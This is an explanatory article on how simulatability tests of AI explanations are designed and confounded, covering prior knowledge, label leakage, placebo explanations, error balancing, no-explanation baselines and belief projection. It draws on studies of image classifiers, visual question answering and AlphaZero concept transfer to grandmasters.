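# No-explanation baselines and prior knowledge in tests of whether explanations help people predict a model

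## What a prediction test measures and what accuracy alone cannot show

Simulatability is the degree to which an observer can predict a machine-learning model's outputs. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make such models understandable, use it to test explanations. They show people an explanation of a model's behaviour, ask them to predict the model's outputs on some inputs, and count how many predictions match. They attribute good predictions to the explanation. Language models now often replace the people, because user studies are expensive and hard to scale.

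People can predict a model well without learning anything from its explanation. A good model is right most of the time, so anyone who can do the same task will agree with it most of the time. People also learn a model's habits from examples of its answers, and some explanations contain the answer. A raw score doesn't separate these sources of accuracy from what people learn from the explanation.

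In a prediction test, a simulator, which can be a person or another model, tries to predict the outputs of a task model. Simulation accuracy is the share of test items on which the simulator's prediction matches the task model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For example, if the task model labels a glowing film review as negative, then "negative" is the right prediction.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

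The term "simulatability" is slightly older than the tests. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) used it for a strict kind of transparency, in which a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. A short decision tree meets this standard. A very deep one does not, and Lipton argues that even a linear model fails once it has enough inputs.

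Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, described the two tests without using the word "simulatability". In forward simulation, a person gets an explanation and an input and must give the model's output, "regardless of the true output". In their version of counterfactual simulation, the person gets an explanation, an input and the output, and must work out what to change so that the model gives a different, desired output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, applied the word to the tests and changed the second one. Free-form edits are slow to collect, so their participants saw an edited input and predicted the model's output on it. The later studies also use "counterfactual simulation" in this sense.

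In forward simulation, for example, someone might read a new film review and predict whether a model will classify it as positive or negative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates counterfactual simulation with a language model that assesses a patient for heart disease. The simulator sees the patient's profile and the model's answer, then predicts the model's answer for a second patient who differs only in age. If the model's answer changes, age mattered, and a good explanation of the first answer should have mentioned it.

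Hase and Bansal value simulatability because it indicates that a person understands why a model produces its outputs. But they use a newer sense of the term that is much weaker than Lipton's. A person only has to match the model's outputs, by any method, and does not need to follow its calculations.

The explanations tested take several forms. An attribution method scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output, and often displays the scores as a heatmap over an image or as highlighted words in a text. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a well-known attribution method that approximates any classifier near a single input. LIME generates variations on the input, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a small linear model whose weights serve as the scores. A written rationale justifies the output in ordinary sentences,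 and now usually comes from a language model. The model may write it after answering, or may reason step by step before answering, in which case researchers treat the reasoning (the "chain of thought") as the explanation.

### Five sources of a correct prediction

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents the problem as a causal diagram in which three things affect the simulator's success: the input, the meaning of the explanation, and whether the explanation gives away the output. Tests with practice examples and human participants add two more. All five can be illustrated with a participant who has correctly predicted that the film-review model will label a review positive.

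Someone who correctly predicts that a model will label a plainly favourable review "positive" may just know the task. The model is usually right, so "positive" is the obvious guess. This is the prior-knowledge confound, in which success comes from knowing the task or concept and not from the explanation. It can be harder to spot in counterfactual tests. Mayne and colleagues take an example from earlier work by Chen and colleagues, in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. The simulator has to predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The reasoning is clear, but the prediction depends on the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which the simulator has to supply from general knowledge.

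Or she may have learned from examples. Many tests open with a practice phase that shows participants inputs next to the model's outputs. After a dozen or so reviews, she might notice without any explanation that the model labels sarcastic ones as positive.

The explanation may have contained the answer, a problem called label leakage. When Hase and Bansal showed people LIME explanations, the display included the model's predicted output along with the word scores. If a participant sees that display beside the review she is being tested on, she can read off the answer. Forward simulation as Doshi-Velez and Kim described it is vulnerable to this problem, and Hase and Bansal list three earlier studies that used the same items for explanation and testing. The simplest remedy is to explain some items and test on others. If the explanation is a written rationale for the test item itself, the analysis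 needs to correct for leakage instead, for example with the method that Hase and colleagues proposed.

She may also have tried harder. In the experiment behind *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), people who thought an AI was helping them performed better and responded faster, although the AI was fake. This held even when the experimenters had told them to expect poor performance from it. An explanation on the screen could similarly prompt people to look again. The participants weren't predicting a model, so the experiment only makes this mechanism plausible for simulation tests.

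The remaining possibility is that she learned about the model from the content of the explanation. Perhaps she had seen in earlier heatmaps that the word "funny" outweighs almost anything else in a review. Of the five possibilities, only this one supports the claim that the explanation works.

| Source of the correct prediction | Control that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the task | Error balancing (below), or a round of predictions from the inputs alone |
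| Examples of the model's behaviour | The same examples without explanations |
| Label leakage | Different items for explaining and for testing, or a check on whether the explanation alone yields the output |
| Extra attention or effort | A placebo explanation |
| Content of the explanation | The real explanation against a placebo, with the other controls in place |

A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but carries no information about the task model, so any benefit must come from its presence. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) ran this control in *Quality Without Usefulness*, using language models in place of people. In one task, the language models judged a model's forecasts of household electricity use, and the placebos were explanations taken from other cases. Accuracy was 0.450 with no explanation, 0.458 with the placebo and 0.479 with the real explanation. They found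 no reliable improvement in accuracy on this or any of their other tasks. The judges did report more confidence when they had an explanation, and the placebo comparison indicated that this came from the presence of text rather than its content.

### A score of 81% for ignoring the model

The film-review classifier in Hase and Bansal's experiment was right on 80.93% of its test reviews. A participant who knew nothing about the classifier and skipped every explanation, but gave the true label of each review in a random sample, would match the classifier whenever it was right. Her simulation accuracy would be about 81%.

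Error balancing removes this advantage. The experimenter chooses test items so that the task model is right on half of them and wrong on half, and the same participant now scores 50%, which is chance level. Hase and Bansal also used equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, so a participant who always answered "positive" would score 50% too. In the counterfactual test, they picked edits so that the output stayed the same half the time, and a participant who always repeated the model's original answer would again score 50%. They also required a prediction on every item, because explanations that apply to only a few inputs could otherwise look better than they are.

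The participant need not be perfect at the task for the arithmetic to hold. Suppose she labels reviews correctly with probability *h*, and does so equally often on the reviews the model gets right and on those it gets wrong. With two possible labels she matches the model when both are right or both are wrong:

- on a random sample, 0.81*h* + 0.19(1 − *h*)
- on a balanced sample, 0.5*h* + 0.5(1 − *h*), which is 0.5 whatever *h* is

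She may not be right equally often on the reviews the model gets right and those it gets wrong, because some reviews are hard for people and models alike. If she is right on 90% of the first group but only 60% of the second, her balanced score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 65%, even though she knows nothing about the model.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language-model simulators a description of a text-classification task and the class names, but no examples or explanations. The task model had classified half the test items correctly and half incorrectly, so always giving the true answer would have scored 0.5. On several datasets, the simulators scored above 0.7. Even if they matched the task model on every item it got right, they must also have matched at least 40% of its errors to score that high. Balancing the items prevents simulators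 from scoring above 0.5 just by knowing the true answers, but a simulator can still score higher by making the same errors as the task model.

Without balancing, a prediction score can beat chance and still be lower than people would get by assuming the AI is always right. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed 183 people pictures of 24 plates of food and had them predict whether a simulated AI would judge the fat content to be above a given percentage. The true fat content was on the screen, and the AI was right 75% of the time. People predicted its judgment correctly 64% of the time, which is better than the 50% expected from guessing, but they would have scored 75% by always giving the true answer. The 64% also can't show whether the explanations helped, because every participant in that experiment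 had them.

### Simulatability gain

A test that measures only simulation accuracy with explanations lacks a no-explanation baseline, which is the accuracy under the same conditions but without the explanations. The simulatability gain is the accuracy with explanations minus this baseline.

Simulatability gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

Suppose a study reports that people predicted a model with 85% accuracy after reading its explanations. The explanations added 25 points if accuracy without them was 60%, added one point if it was 84%, and made people's predictions worse if it was 90%. The 85% figure is compatible with all three cases, but some published work reports only accuracy with explanations. Mayne and colleagues point out that the counterfactual measure of Chen and colleagues has this limitation.

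The baseline limits how large the gain can be. From 84%, accuracy can rise by at most 16 points. Mayne and colleagues therefore also divide the gain by the room left for improvement, which is 1 minus the baseline. By that measure, the one-point gain over 84% is about 6% of what was possible, and the 25-point gain over 60% is about 63%. When the baseline is close to 100%, the denominator is so small that chance variation can change the result greatly.

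Mohseni and colleagues, in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018), found that most studies in the field compare explanations with a no-explanation condition, and they mention a proposal to use placebos instead. Yet Hase and Bansal wrote in 2020 that no earlier forward simulation test had compared explained examples with the same examples unexplained. That comparison takes more care than just leaving out the explanations, because everything else has to stay the same.

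Studies also differ in what they give the baseline simulator. Hase and colleagues give it only the input. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, it also gets practice examples with the model's outputs. Mayne and colleagues give it the original question, the model's answer to that question and the new question, so it can already use the first answer to predict the second. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) does the same. A baseline with more information leaves less for the explanation to add, so a five-point gain in one design is hard to compare with a five-point gain in another.

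Even a large gain in accuracy may come from information about the task rather than about the model being predicted. Hong and Roth had one language model, GPT-5-mini, predict how three smaller ones would answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Chains of thought from one of the three, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, raised exact matches by 24.0 percentage points when GPT-5-mini was predicting Llama itself. The same chains of thought raised exact matches by an average of 18.2 points, about three quarters as much, when it was predicting the other two models. Hong and Roth conclude that the reasoning mostly supplied information about the task, with a smaller part specific to Llama. Neither error balancing nor an ordinary no-explanation baseline detects task knowledge that comes from the explanation. Only a test that uses one model's explanations to predict another can measure it.

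### The same people twice, or different people

A gain compares two conditions, and an experimenter can fill them with the same participants or with different ones.

Hase and Bansal tested the same participants without and then with explanations. In their forward test, people studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, predicted the model's outputs on new items, studied the same 16 examples again with explanations, and then predicted the same new items again. This within-participants design cancels out differences in ability, but some of the improvement may be regression to the mean, since people who did badly by chance the first time tend to do better the second time regardless of what happens in between. Hase and Bansal checked for this. Their largest gains came from groups whose first-round average was already above the overall average or, in one case, within 1.15 points of it, so regression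 is unlikely to have produced them. Some of the improvement may also come from practice, because by the second round everyone has seen the examples again and attempted the questions once, and the design has no comparable check for this.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) split 189 people into three groups of 63, who practised choosing the best age to claim a US Social Security pension. One group got no explanations, one got placebo explanations that contained no new information, and one got informative explanations. All three then took a test without help. The informative group made smaller errors than the placebo group, which did no better than the group with no explanations. This between-participants design prevents carryover from one condition to another, but the groups can differ by chance, and it takes many people to make such differences small. Even with 63 people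 per group, the informative group's errors were not significantly smaller than the no-explanation group's (p = .073), although its bonus payments, which depended on the same answers, were significantly higher.

The choice matters less when the simulators are language models. A model that starts from a fresh prompt has no memory of the previous one, so an experimenter can test it on the same item with and without the explanation and avoid practice effects.

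### Predicting a model and working with one

Shymanski and colleagues scored people on finding the best filing age, which is a different skill from predicting what a fallible model will output. Doshi-Velez and Kim had already distinguished tests on a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, from simplified tests of an explanation's quality, which include forward and counterfactual simulation. Doing the task correctly and predicting the model require different answers whenever the model is wrong. If a classifier labels a favourable review negative, someone predicting its output should answer "negative" even though the review is positive.

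Buçinca and colleagues ran both kinds of test with the same plates of food. In the prediction experiment, accuracy was 64% with each of two styles of explanation, one showing similar plates and the other listing the ingredients the AI had recognised. In a second experiment, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. They were right 46% of the time alone, 68% with the AI's recommendation, and 74% with the recommendation and an explanation. The two styles, which had led to the same accuracy in the prediction experiment, led to different accuracy here when the AI was wrong. People who saw similar plates gave the right answer 63% of the time, compared with 48% for people who saw ingredient lists.

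The comparison is imperfect because the explanations in the second experiment also indicated the AI's recommendation. But Buçinca and colleagues give a sensible reason for the mismatch. A prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can skip it and accept the recommendation. High simulation accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an explanation will help a doctor or a loan officer decide well. It is evidence on the narrower question of whether people can anticipate what the model will do, including where it will fail. Below, "accuracy" means accuracy at predicting the task model.

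## What people expect of a model before they see any explanation

A no-explanation baseline depends on what people already assume about a model. They mostly assume that it will answer as they would, which researchers call belief projection. Projection makes people good at predicting a model's correct answers and bad at predicting its mistakes. It also affects how they interpret explanations.

### Guessing a robot's answers

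In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) told online participants that a robot had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes. The robot was a version of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. For each of 150 pictures, participants saw two categories, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and guessed which one the robot had chosen. They never learned whether their guesses were correct. The classifier had been right on 50 pictures and wrong on 100. When it was wrong, the two options were the true category and the classifier's answer, so anyone who picked the true category mispredicted the classifier.

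The analysis covers 631 people in 15 conditions, which differed in whether the categories had names or only letters, whether participants saw example images from each category, and whether they saw heatmaps of the pixels that influenced the classifier. The main comparison is between 76 people who saw only the picture and the category names and 66 who also saw heatmaps and examples chosen to be helpful. The table compares their accuracy with that of two imaginary participants.

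| Participant | Classifier right (50 pictures) | Classifier wrong (100 pictures) | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the true category | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Real, no explanation | 85.3% | 32.5% | 49.8% |
| Real, examples and heatmaps | 78.9% | 44.0% | 55.0% |

People without explanations mostly picked the true category, even though the instructions had warned them that the classifier made mistakes. They picked it for 85% of the pictures the classifier got right and for about two thirds of those it got wrong. Their overall score was about what random guessing would have given.

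Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, found much the same with 89 images, of which ResNet-50 had classified 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. In 73% of their predictions, the 41 people without explanations expected the classifier to choose the true category. The paper's regression implies that their predictions were 86% accurate when the classifier was right and 33% accurate when it was wrong. For another 46 people, who saw heatmaps but no examples, the figures were 83% and 47%.

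### Expecting agreement or expecting the right answer

These results fit belief projection, but participants may simply have assumed that computers are usually right. Most people can easily label a picture of a barn, so their own answer is nearly always the right one. Neither experiment asked participants how they would have labelled the pictures. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) provides independent evidence of high expectations, reporting that people tend to overestimate how well AI performs relative to themselves.

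People's predictions of a model can follow their own choices even when a question has no right answer. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), 300 people made nine economic choices, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on a user's behalf, and earned a bonus if they came within 10% of its average answer. The chatbot was GPT-4o, but participants didn't know that. In all nine problems, people's predictions rose with their own choices, with regression slopes between 0.15 and 0.49. In the token-giving problem the slope was 0.35, so people who gave 10 more tokens predicted, on average, that the chatbot would give 3.5 more.

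Participants might simply have repeated the answers they had just given, so He and colleagues also asked them to predict how the chatbot would split 200 tokens, a choice they had not faced themselves. Those who had been more generous in the other giving problems still expected more generosity from the chatbot, while their choices about risky bets explained little of the difference in predictions. People who used AI more often were not clearly less likely to project their own choices onto the chatbot. When 300 other people predicted human choices instead, the slopes relating their own choices to their predictions were similar in size.

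Slopes this far below 1 mean that people only partly project their own choices onto the chatbot. On average, people gave away 27 of the 100 tokens and expected the chatbot to give 32, which was still far below the 49 that GPT-4o gave.

People also project their sense of difficulty onto a model, expecting it to do worse on problems that people find hard. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, used 414 school mathematics problems. A 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% of them right, and its accuracy was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants still lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's success by about 3 points for every 10-point rise in the human failure rate, compared with 6.5 points when they were predicting another person.

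In another experiment, with 117 people, Dreyfuss and Raux varied how they presented the AI. When it had a name and a human-like manner, 34% of participants ended up handing it every task, including those that people did better, compared with 15% when it was a neutral "black box". They attribute the lower figure to weaker projection, though they measured delegation, not predictions. If they are right, calling a classifier a "robot" may affect the baseline in a prediction test.

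People's expectation that an AI will find the same tasks hard as humans do doesn't always affect how they use it. Dreyfuss and Raux found that people lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one. But in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, a diagram-generation experiment with 577 people, errors on easy tasks did not reduce use of the AI significantly more than errors on hard ones.

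### From a heatmap to a prediction

The 2022 paper also offers a theory of how people get from a heatmap to a prediction. They start from a default expectation, the answer they would predict without any explanation. They then compare the heatmap with the ones they would have drawn to justify each possible answer. The more closely it matches the one they would have drawn for an answer, the more they shift towards that answer.

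Yang and colleagues measured both ingredients. The default for each image came from the people who saw no heatmaps. For the comparison, a drawing experiment had other people mark the regions that mattered for each category, 65 of them for the true category and 72 for the alternative, after exclusions. The similarity *s* between the classifier's heatmap and the average drawing is the cosine similarity of their pixel values. It is 1 when the two have the same pattern and 0 when they don't overlap. A rule from psychology, Shepard's law of generalization, then turns similarity into a weight that falls off exponentially as the two maps diverge:

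weight = λ exp(−λ(1 − *s*))

The constant λ sets how quickly the weight falls, and it is the only number fitted to the data. Bayes' rule combines the weights with the defaults. For two categories A and B:

P(A given the heatmap) = P(A) × weight of A / [P(A) × weight of A + P(B) × weight of B]

For one image in the experiment, people chose between "toaster", the true category, and "quill", the classifier's answer. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that without a heatmap people put the chance of "toaster" at 80% and of "quill" at 20%. Suppose also that the heatmap has a similarity of 0.4 to their drawing for the toaster and 0.8 to their drawing for the quill, and that λ is 5.

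- weight of "toaster": 5 × exp(−3) = 0.25
- weight of "quill": 5 × exp(−1) = 1.84
- P("quill" given the heatmap): 0.20 × 1.84 / (0.20 × 1.84 + 0.80 × 0.25) = 0.65

The heatmap has turned a wrong prediction into a right one. If the similarities were reversed, the chance of "quill" would drop to about 3%, and people would be more confident in the wrong answer than before. In the real experiment, accuracy was 8 points higher on average with the heatmap than without it, but it was lower on 33 of the 89 images.

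Across images, the theory's predictions correlated strongly with people's answers (a rank correlation of 0.86). This correlation somewhat overstates the theory's accuracy, because the defaults are themselves real people's answers to the same images. A fairer test compares the full theory with the defaults alone, which leave out the comparison step. The full theory had a significantly smaller prediction error. It also beat versions with a cruder measure of similarity or with a weight that didn't fall steadily.

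Some evidence from text also supports the comparison step. Participants in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) rated words highlighted by people as better explanations than words highlighted by an attribution method, but only when the AI's answer was correct. The researchers interpret this to mean that participants expected certain words and gave higher ratings when they saw them. The researchers had noticed the same bias in themselves while choosing explanations for the study. However, participants were rating quality, and a highly rated explanation does not necessarily lead to better predictions.

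In both image experiments, people saw a heatmap for the test image itself, so they could infer the classifier's answer from the highlighted region. The results show that people can interpret a heatmap, but not that they could predict the classifier's answer on a new image without one.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

As in the film-review arithmetic, someone who labels images correctly with probability *h* and expects the classifier to agree with her scores *h* on images the classifier gets right and 1 − *h* on images it gets wrong. The gap between the two scores widens as she gets better at the task. Error balancing averages the two scores, which hides this gap. A balanced score of 59% could come from someone who scores 59% on both kinds of image, or from someone who scores 85% where the classifier is right and 33% where it is wrong.

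The proportions can even decide whether an explanation seems to help. In the 2021 experiment, examples and heatmaps cost people about 6 points where the classifier was right and gained them about 11 where it was wrong. If those accuracies stayed the same on other mixtures of items, the overall effect would be:

| Share of items the classifier gets right | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
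|---|---|---|
| 33% (as tested) | 50% | 55% |
| 50% | 59% | 61% |
| 90% | 80% | 75% |

The gain disappears when the classifier is right on about 64% of the items, and above that the same explanations lower the overall score. If a study reports both accuracies, readers can calculate the effect for any mixture.

The two figures also suggest that the heatmaps gave people some information about which images the classifier got wrong. If the heatmaps had only increased doubt about the classifier, people would have abandoned the true category more often whatever the image. In the 2022 experiment, accuracy on correctly classified images fell from 86% to 83%, which would mean abandoning the true category about 3.5% of the time. Doing the same on misclassified images would raise accuracy there by about 2 points, but it rose by 14. Even a 10-point fall on correctly classified images would account for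 only about 8 of those 14 points.

### Prior knowledge as an ingredient

So far, prior knowledge has looked like a nuisance. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, argue that people often can't use an explanation without it. (This is a different Chen from the one behind the hummingbird example.) They distinguish predicting the model's output from knowing the right answer and from spotting the model's errors, and they prove a separate result for each situation:

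- If people can't see the output, an explanation derived from the model can improve their predictions of it, even without assumptions about what they know of the task.
- If people can see the output, such an explanation can't help them find the right answer or spot an error unless they bring some knowledge of the task. The explanation comes from the model alone, so it holds no further information about the truth.

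They illustrate this with an alien who understands no human language and has to sort texts by topic. If the word "basketball" is highlighted, the alien can learn that the model associates this string with the sports category. But it can't tell whether the association makes sense, whereas a person can, and might notice that a model has relied on something irrelevant. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) makes a similar point about mazes, where nobody can check a proposed route without knowing what counts as a valid path.

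The result for hidden outputs describes what an ideal reasoner could extract from the explanation, so it doesn't show that people can predict a model without task knowledge. The alien has to learn somehow that "basketball" goes with sports, for example by seeing the word highlighted beside the model's output several times, before it can use the highlight on a new text. The theory of heatmaps also implies that people need task knowledge. Someone who doesn't know what a quill or a toaster looks like has no drawing of either to compare with the heatmap, so both similarities are equal and the prediction stays at the default.

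The 2021 experiment offers a partial test, because seven raters had judged how familiar each pair of categories was. Without explanations, people predicted the classifier more accurately on familiar categories when it was right and less accurately when it was wrong, as expected if they project their own judgments onto it. Heatmaps helped most with the classifier's errors on familiar categories. This may be because people read heatmaps better when they know the categories. To notice that the classifier has attended to the weathervane and neglected the barn, a person has to know what a barn looks like. But projection also lowers accuracy most on these errors, which leaves heatmaps more to correct, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Example images helped most with correct answers on unfamiliar categories, perhaps because they supplied the missing knowledge.

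In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, 242 people judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Everyone saw the person's age and education, an AI's prediction, and which of the two features had mattered more to it. The 106 participants who saw the features labelled only "A" and "B" agreed with the AI 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the rest. The size of this gap depends on the design, since half the predictions went against common sense and only people who knew what the features meant could object. A comparison that held the predictions constant is more informative. Among 70 people who considered education more important than age, agreement was 90.7% when the explanation highlighted education and 83.6% when it highlighted age. Task knowledge therefore changed how people responded to an explanation. However, participants could see the AI's prediction when deciding whether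 to agree, so the experiment did not test whether they could predict it.

Prior knowledge affects a prediction test in two ways. It helps people guess the model's answer without an explanation, and it helps them interpret the explanation when they get one. Subtracting the no-explanation baseline score removes the first effect but not the second. Recruiting people who know nothing about the task would remove both, and could make a useful explanation look useless. Poché and colleagues found the opposite problem with language models used as simulators, which can rely so heavily on task knowledge that they bypass the explanation.

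A direct test would give explanations to only some of the people who know the task and some of those who don't, then compare how much the explanations help each group. The income experiment varied participants' knowledge but gave everyone an explanation. The 2021 experiment replaced category names with letters in some conditions but always showed example images with them, so even those participants could learn what the categories looked like.

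## Learning from a model's answers alone: visual question answering and chess

The people who guessed a robot's image labels never found out whether they were right, so nothing corrected their habit of expecting it to label images correctly. People who see a model's answers can learn to predict it much better, even without explanations. An experiment on visual question answering shows this clearly because it included a comparison group that saw no answers. A study in which chess grandmasters learned from the program AlphaZero found a similar improvement but had no such group.

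### Fifty images with feedback

In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers questions about images, asked in ordinary language. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) used a model that picked every answer from a fixed list of 1,000. An earlier paper from the same group, *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), describes how the model behaved. It was right about 62% of the time on a standard test. It often answered "2" when a question began "How many", and it answered even when the question made no sense for the image. For example, when asked the colour of the grass in a picture without grass, it tended to name a dominant colour in the picture.

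The 2018 experiment had two tasks, and only the second is forward simulation in the usual sense. In the first, called failure prediction, people saw an image and a question and said whether the model would answer correctly. They didn't see the model's answer, because then they could simply have checked it. In the second, called knowledge prediction, people picked the model's exact answer from the list of 1,000.

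Each of the 280 participants did one task and got one question, such as "Is it raining?" or "What color is the umbrella?", for 100 images. The first 50 were for training and the last 50 for testing. During training, people in the feedback condition made a guess and then learned whether the model had been right or what it had answered, depending on the task. They also saw a running score. People in the no-feedback condition learned nothing about the model's behaviour, and nobody got feedback during the test.

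For the answer task, the researchers paired the questions with random images. Earlier work had found that in about 79% of such pairs, the question doesn't apply to the image. This weakens the prior-knowledge confound, because being good at answering questions about pictures gives someone little advantage when a question has no correct answer, such as what colour the umbrella is in a picture without one.

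| Strategy or group | Predicting failure | Predicting the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always say the model is correct | 58.3% | – |
| Always give its most common answer overall ("no") | – | 13.4% |
| Always give its most common answer to that question | – | 31.4% |
| People without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| People with feedback | 75.8% | 51.1% |

Feedback added 13 points in the failure task and 30 in the answer task. Some of the 30 points may reflect shallow learning. Someone who learned only the model's most common answer to the question would score 31%, 10 points more than people managed without feedback. People also learned the model's vocabulary, for example that it answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" rather than a clock time. With feedback they reached 51%, and the other 20 points require some idea of how the model's answer changed from image to image. Chandrasekaran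 and colleagues report, for instance, that people realised the model couldn't count in detail and that it relied on the rough layout of the scene.

The gain in the failure task is harder to break down. Since each person saw only one question, feedback could have taught some of them that the model usually fails at, say, counting people, and they could then have predicted failure every time. The paper doesn't give the score for that strategy.

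Longer experience may teach people more. In a shorter version of the failure task without feedback, a VQA researcher scored 80% and a computer-vision researcher from outside VQA scored 60%. A comparison of two people is only anecdotal, but it is a reason to ask what participants already know about the kind of model they are predicting.

### What the explanations added

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tried three kinds of explanation. The first was a bar chart that showed the model's confidence in its five most likely answers but not the answers themselves. The second showed which parts of the image and which words of the question the model had attended to. The third was a heatmap from Grad-CAM, an attribution method for image networks.

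They added these explanations in three ways:

- with feedback, during both training and testing
- without feedback, during testing only
- with feedback, during training only

None of these explanations made a statistically significant difference compared with the matching group that had none, whether or not people also got feedback. Fifty examples with feedback did improve people's predictions a great deal.

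The experiment could still have missed a small effect. It had two tasks with at least five conditions each, so conditions averaged no more than 28 people, spread over seven questions of very different difficulty. A gain of 13 points is detectable in groups of that size, but a gain of 3 or 4 points might not be.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict the model's failures, and the results suggest why the bar chart didn't help. A small neural network that received the five confidence values reached 61% accuracy, only 3 points better than always saying that the model is correct, so the chart gave people little to use. The heatmaps did hold some information about failures. A network that received the question and the Grad-CAM heatmap reached 73%, compared with 65% for one that received the question and ordinary image features. But the network had a large training set from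 which to learn what the heatmaps meant, while people had 50 images. People may also see patterns in explanations that aren't there. The researchers found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" when they tried the tasks themselves.

This study is one of three that Hase and Bansal criticised for explaining and testing the same items. The criticism fits the conditions in which people saw a heatmap or bar chart next to the image they were being tested on. But label leakage makes explanations look more useful than they are, and here they looked useless, so the criticism is no reason to doubt the negative result.

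The criticism also doesn't apply to the people who saw explanations only during training. They studied 50 examples with explanations and then predicted the model's behavior on new images without help. Comparing them with the people who had only feedback is close to the comparison that Hase and Bansal said nobody had made, although Hase and Bansal's own version had stricter controls.

### Grandmasters and AlphaZero's moves

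AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and is stronger than any human player. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas in its play that human players don't use and tried to teach those ideas to grandmasters.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. The researchers compared the line of play it preferred with inferior lines it had considered, and searched for a direction in the network's internal activations that separated the two at every step. Each direction counts as a "concept". They kept a concept only if positions that illustrate it could teach an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero to choose the same moves as the full version. They also required that AlphaZero's games represent the concept better than human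 games do. The method doesn't name or describe the concepts, so people have to learn them from example positions.

Four grandmasters took part, all of them current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase:

1. They solved a first set of puzzles.
2. They studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's move and the continuation it had calculated.
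3. They solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts.

Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting the repeats in the second phase. The researchers divided the puzzles at random between the first and third phases and gave every player a different set of concepts.

A player solved a puzzle by choosing AlphaZero's move, so the score measures simulation accuracy, even though players were looking for the best move and not trying to imitate a program. Error balancing isn't possible because AlphaZero's move also defines the right answer.

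| Player | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

The journal article gives a gain of 6% for player 4, which doesn't match its own counts. The figure matches the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), where this player went from 38% to 44%.

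Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain about seven standard errors, but that standard error seems too small. Given eight increases, two decreases and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the ordinary standard error across the 13 concepts can't be much below 0.32, so the gain is at most about 2.7 standard errors. Player 1 also accounts for five of the 11 extra puzzles. The other three players went from solving 13 of 40 puzzles to 19 of 39, a difference that chance could easily produce. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger study.

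### What else could have raised the scores

No grandmaster took both tests without seeing AlphaZero's solutions in between. The rise from 25% to 47% therefore includes the effects of anything else that changed between the first phase and the third.

Practice is one possible explanation. A dozen puzzles won't make a world champion noticeably better at chess, but they can teach him what kind of test he is taking. In one of the published positions, most players would continue an attack on the king with a rook, while AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. After several solutions like that, a player might start to distrust the natural move and find some of AlphaZero's moves without grasping any particular concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but reply that top players routinely look for unobvious ideas anyway. The reply has some force, but without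 a comparison group it's hard to know how much. A player who had learned to expect strange moves would still have learned something general about AlphaZero from its answers, but not the concepts the researchers set out to teach.

The pattern of individual gains fits regression to the mean. The player with the lowest first score improved most and the one with the highest improved least, as would happen if luck had affected the first scores. But regression to the mean doesn't explain why the group as a whole improved, because the researchers chose the players for their chess titles, not for low first scores.

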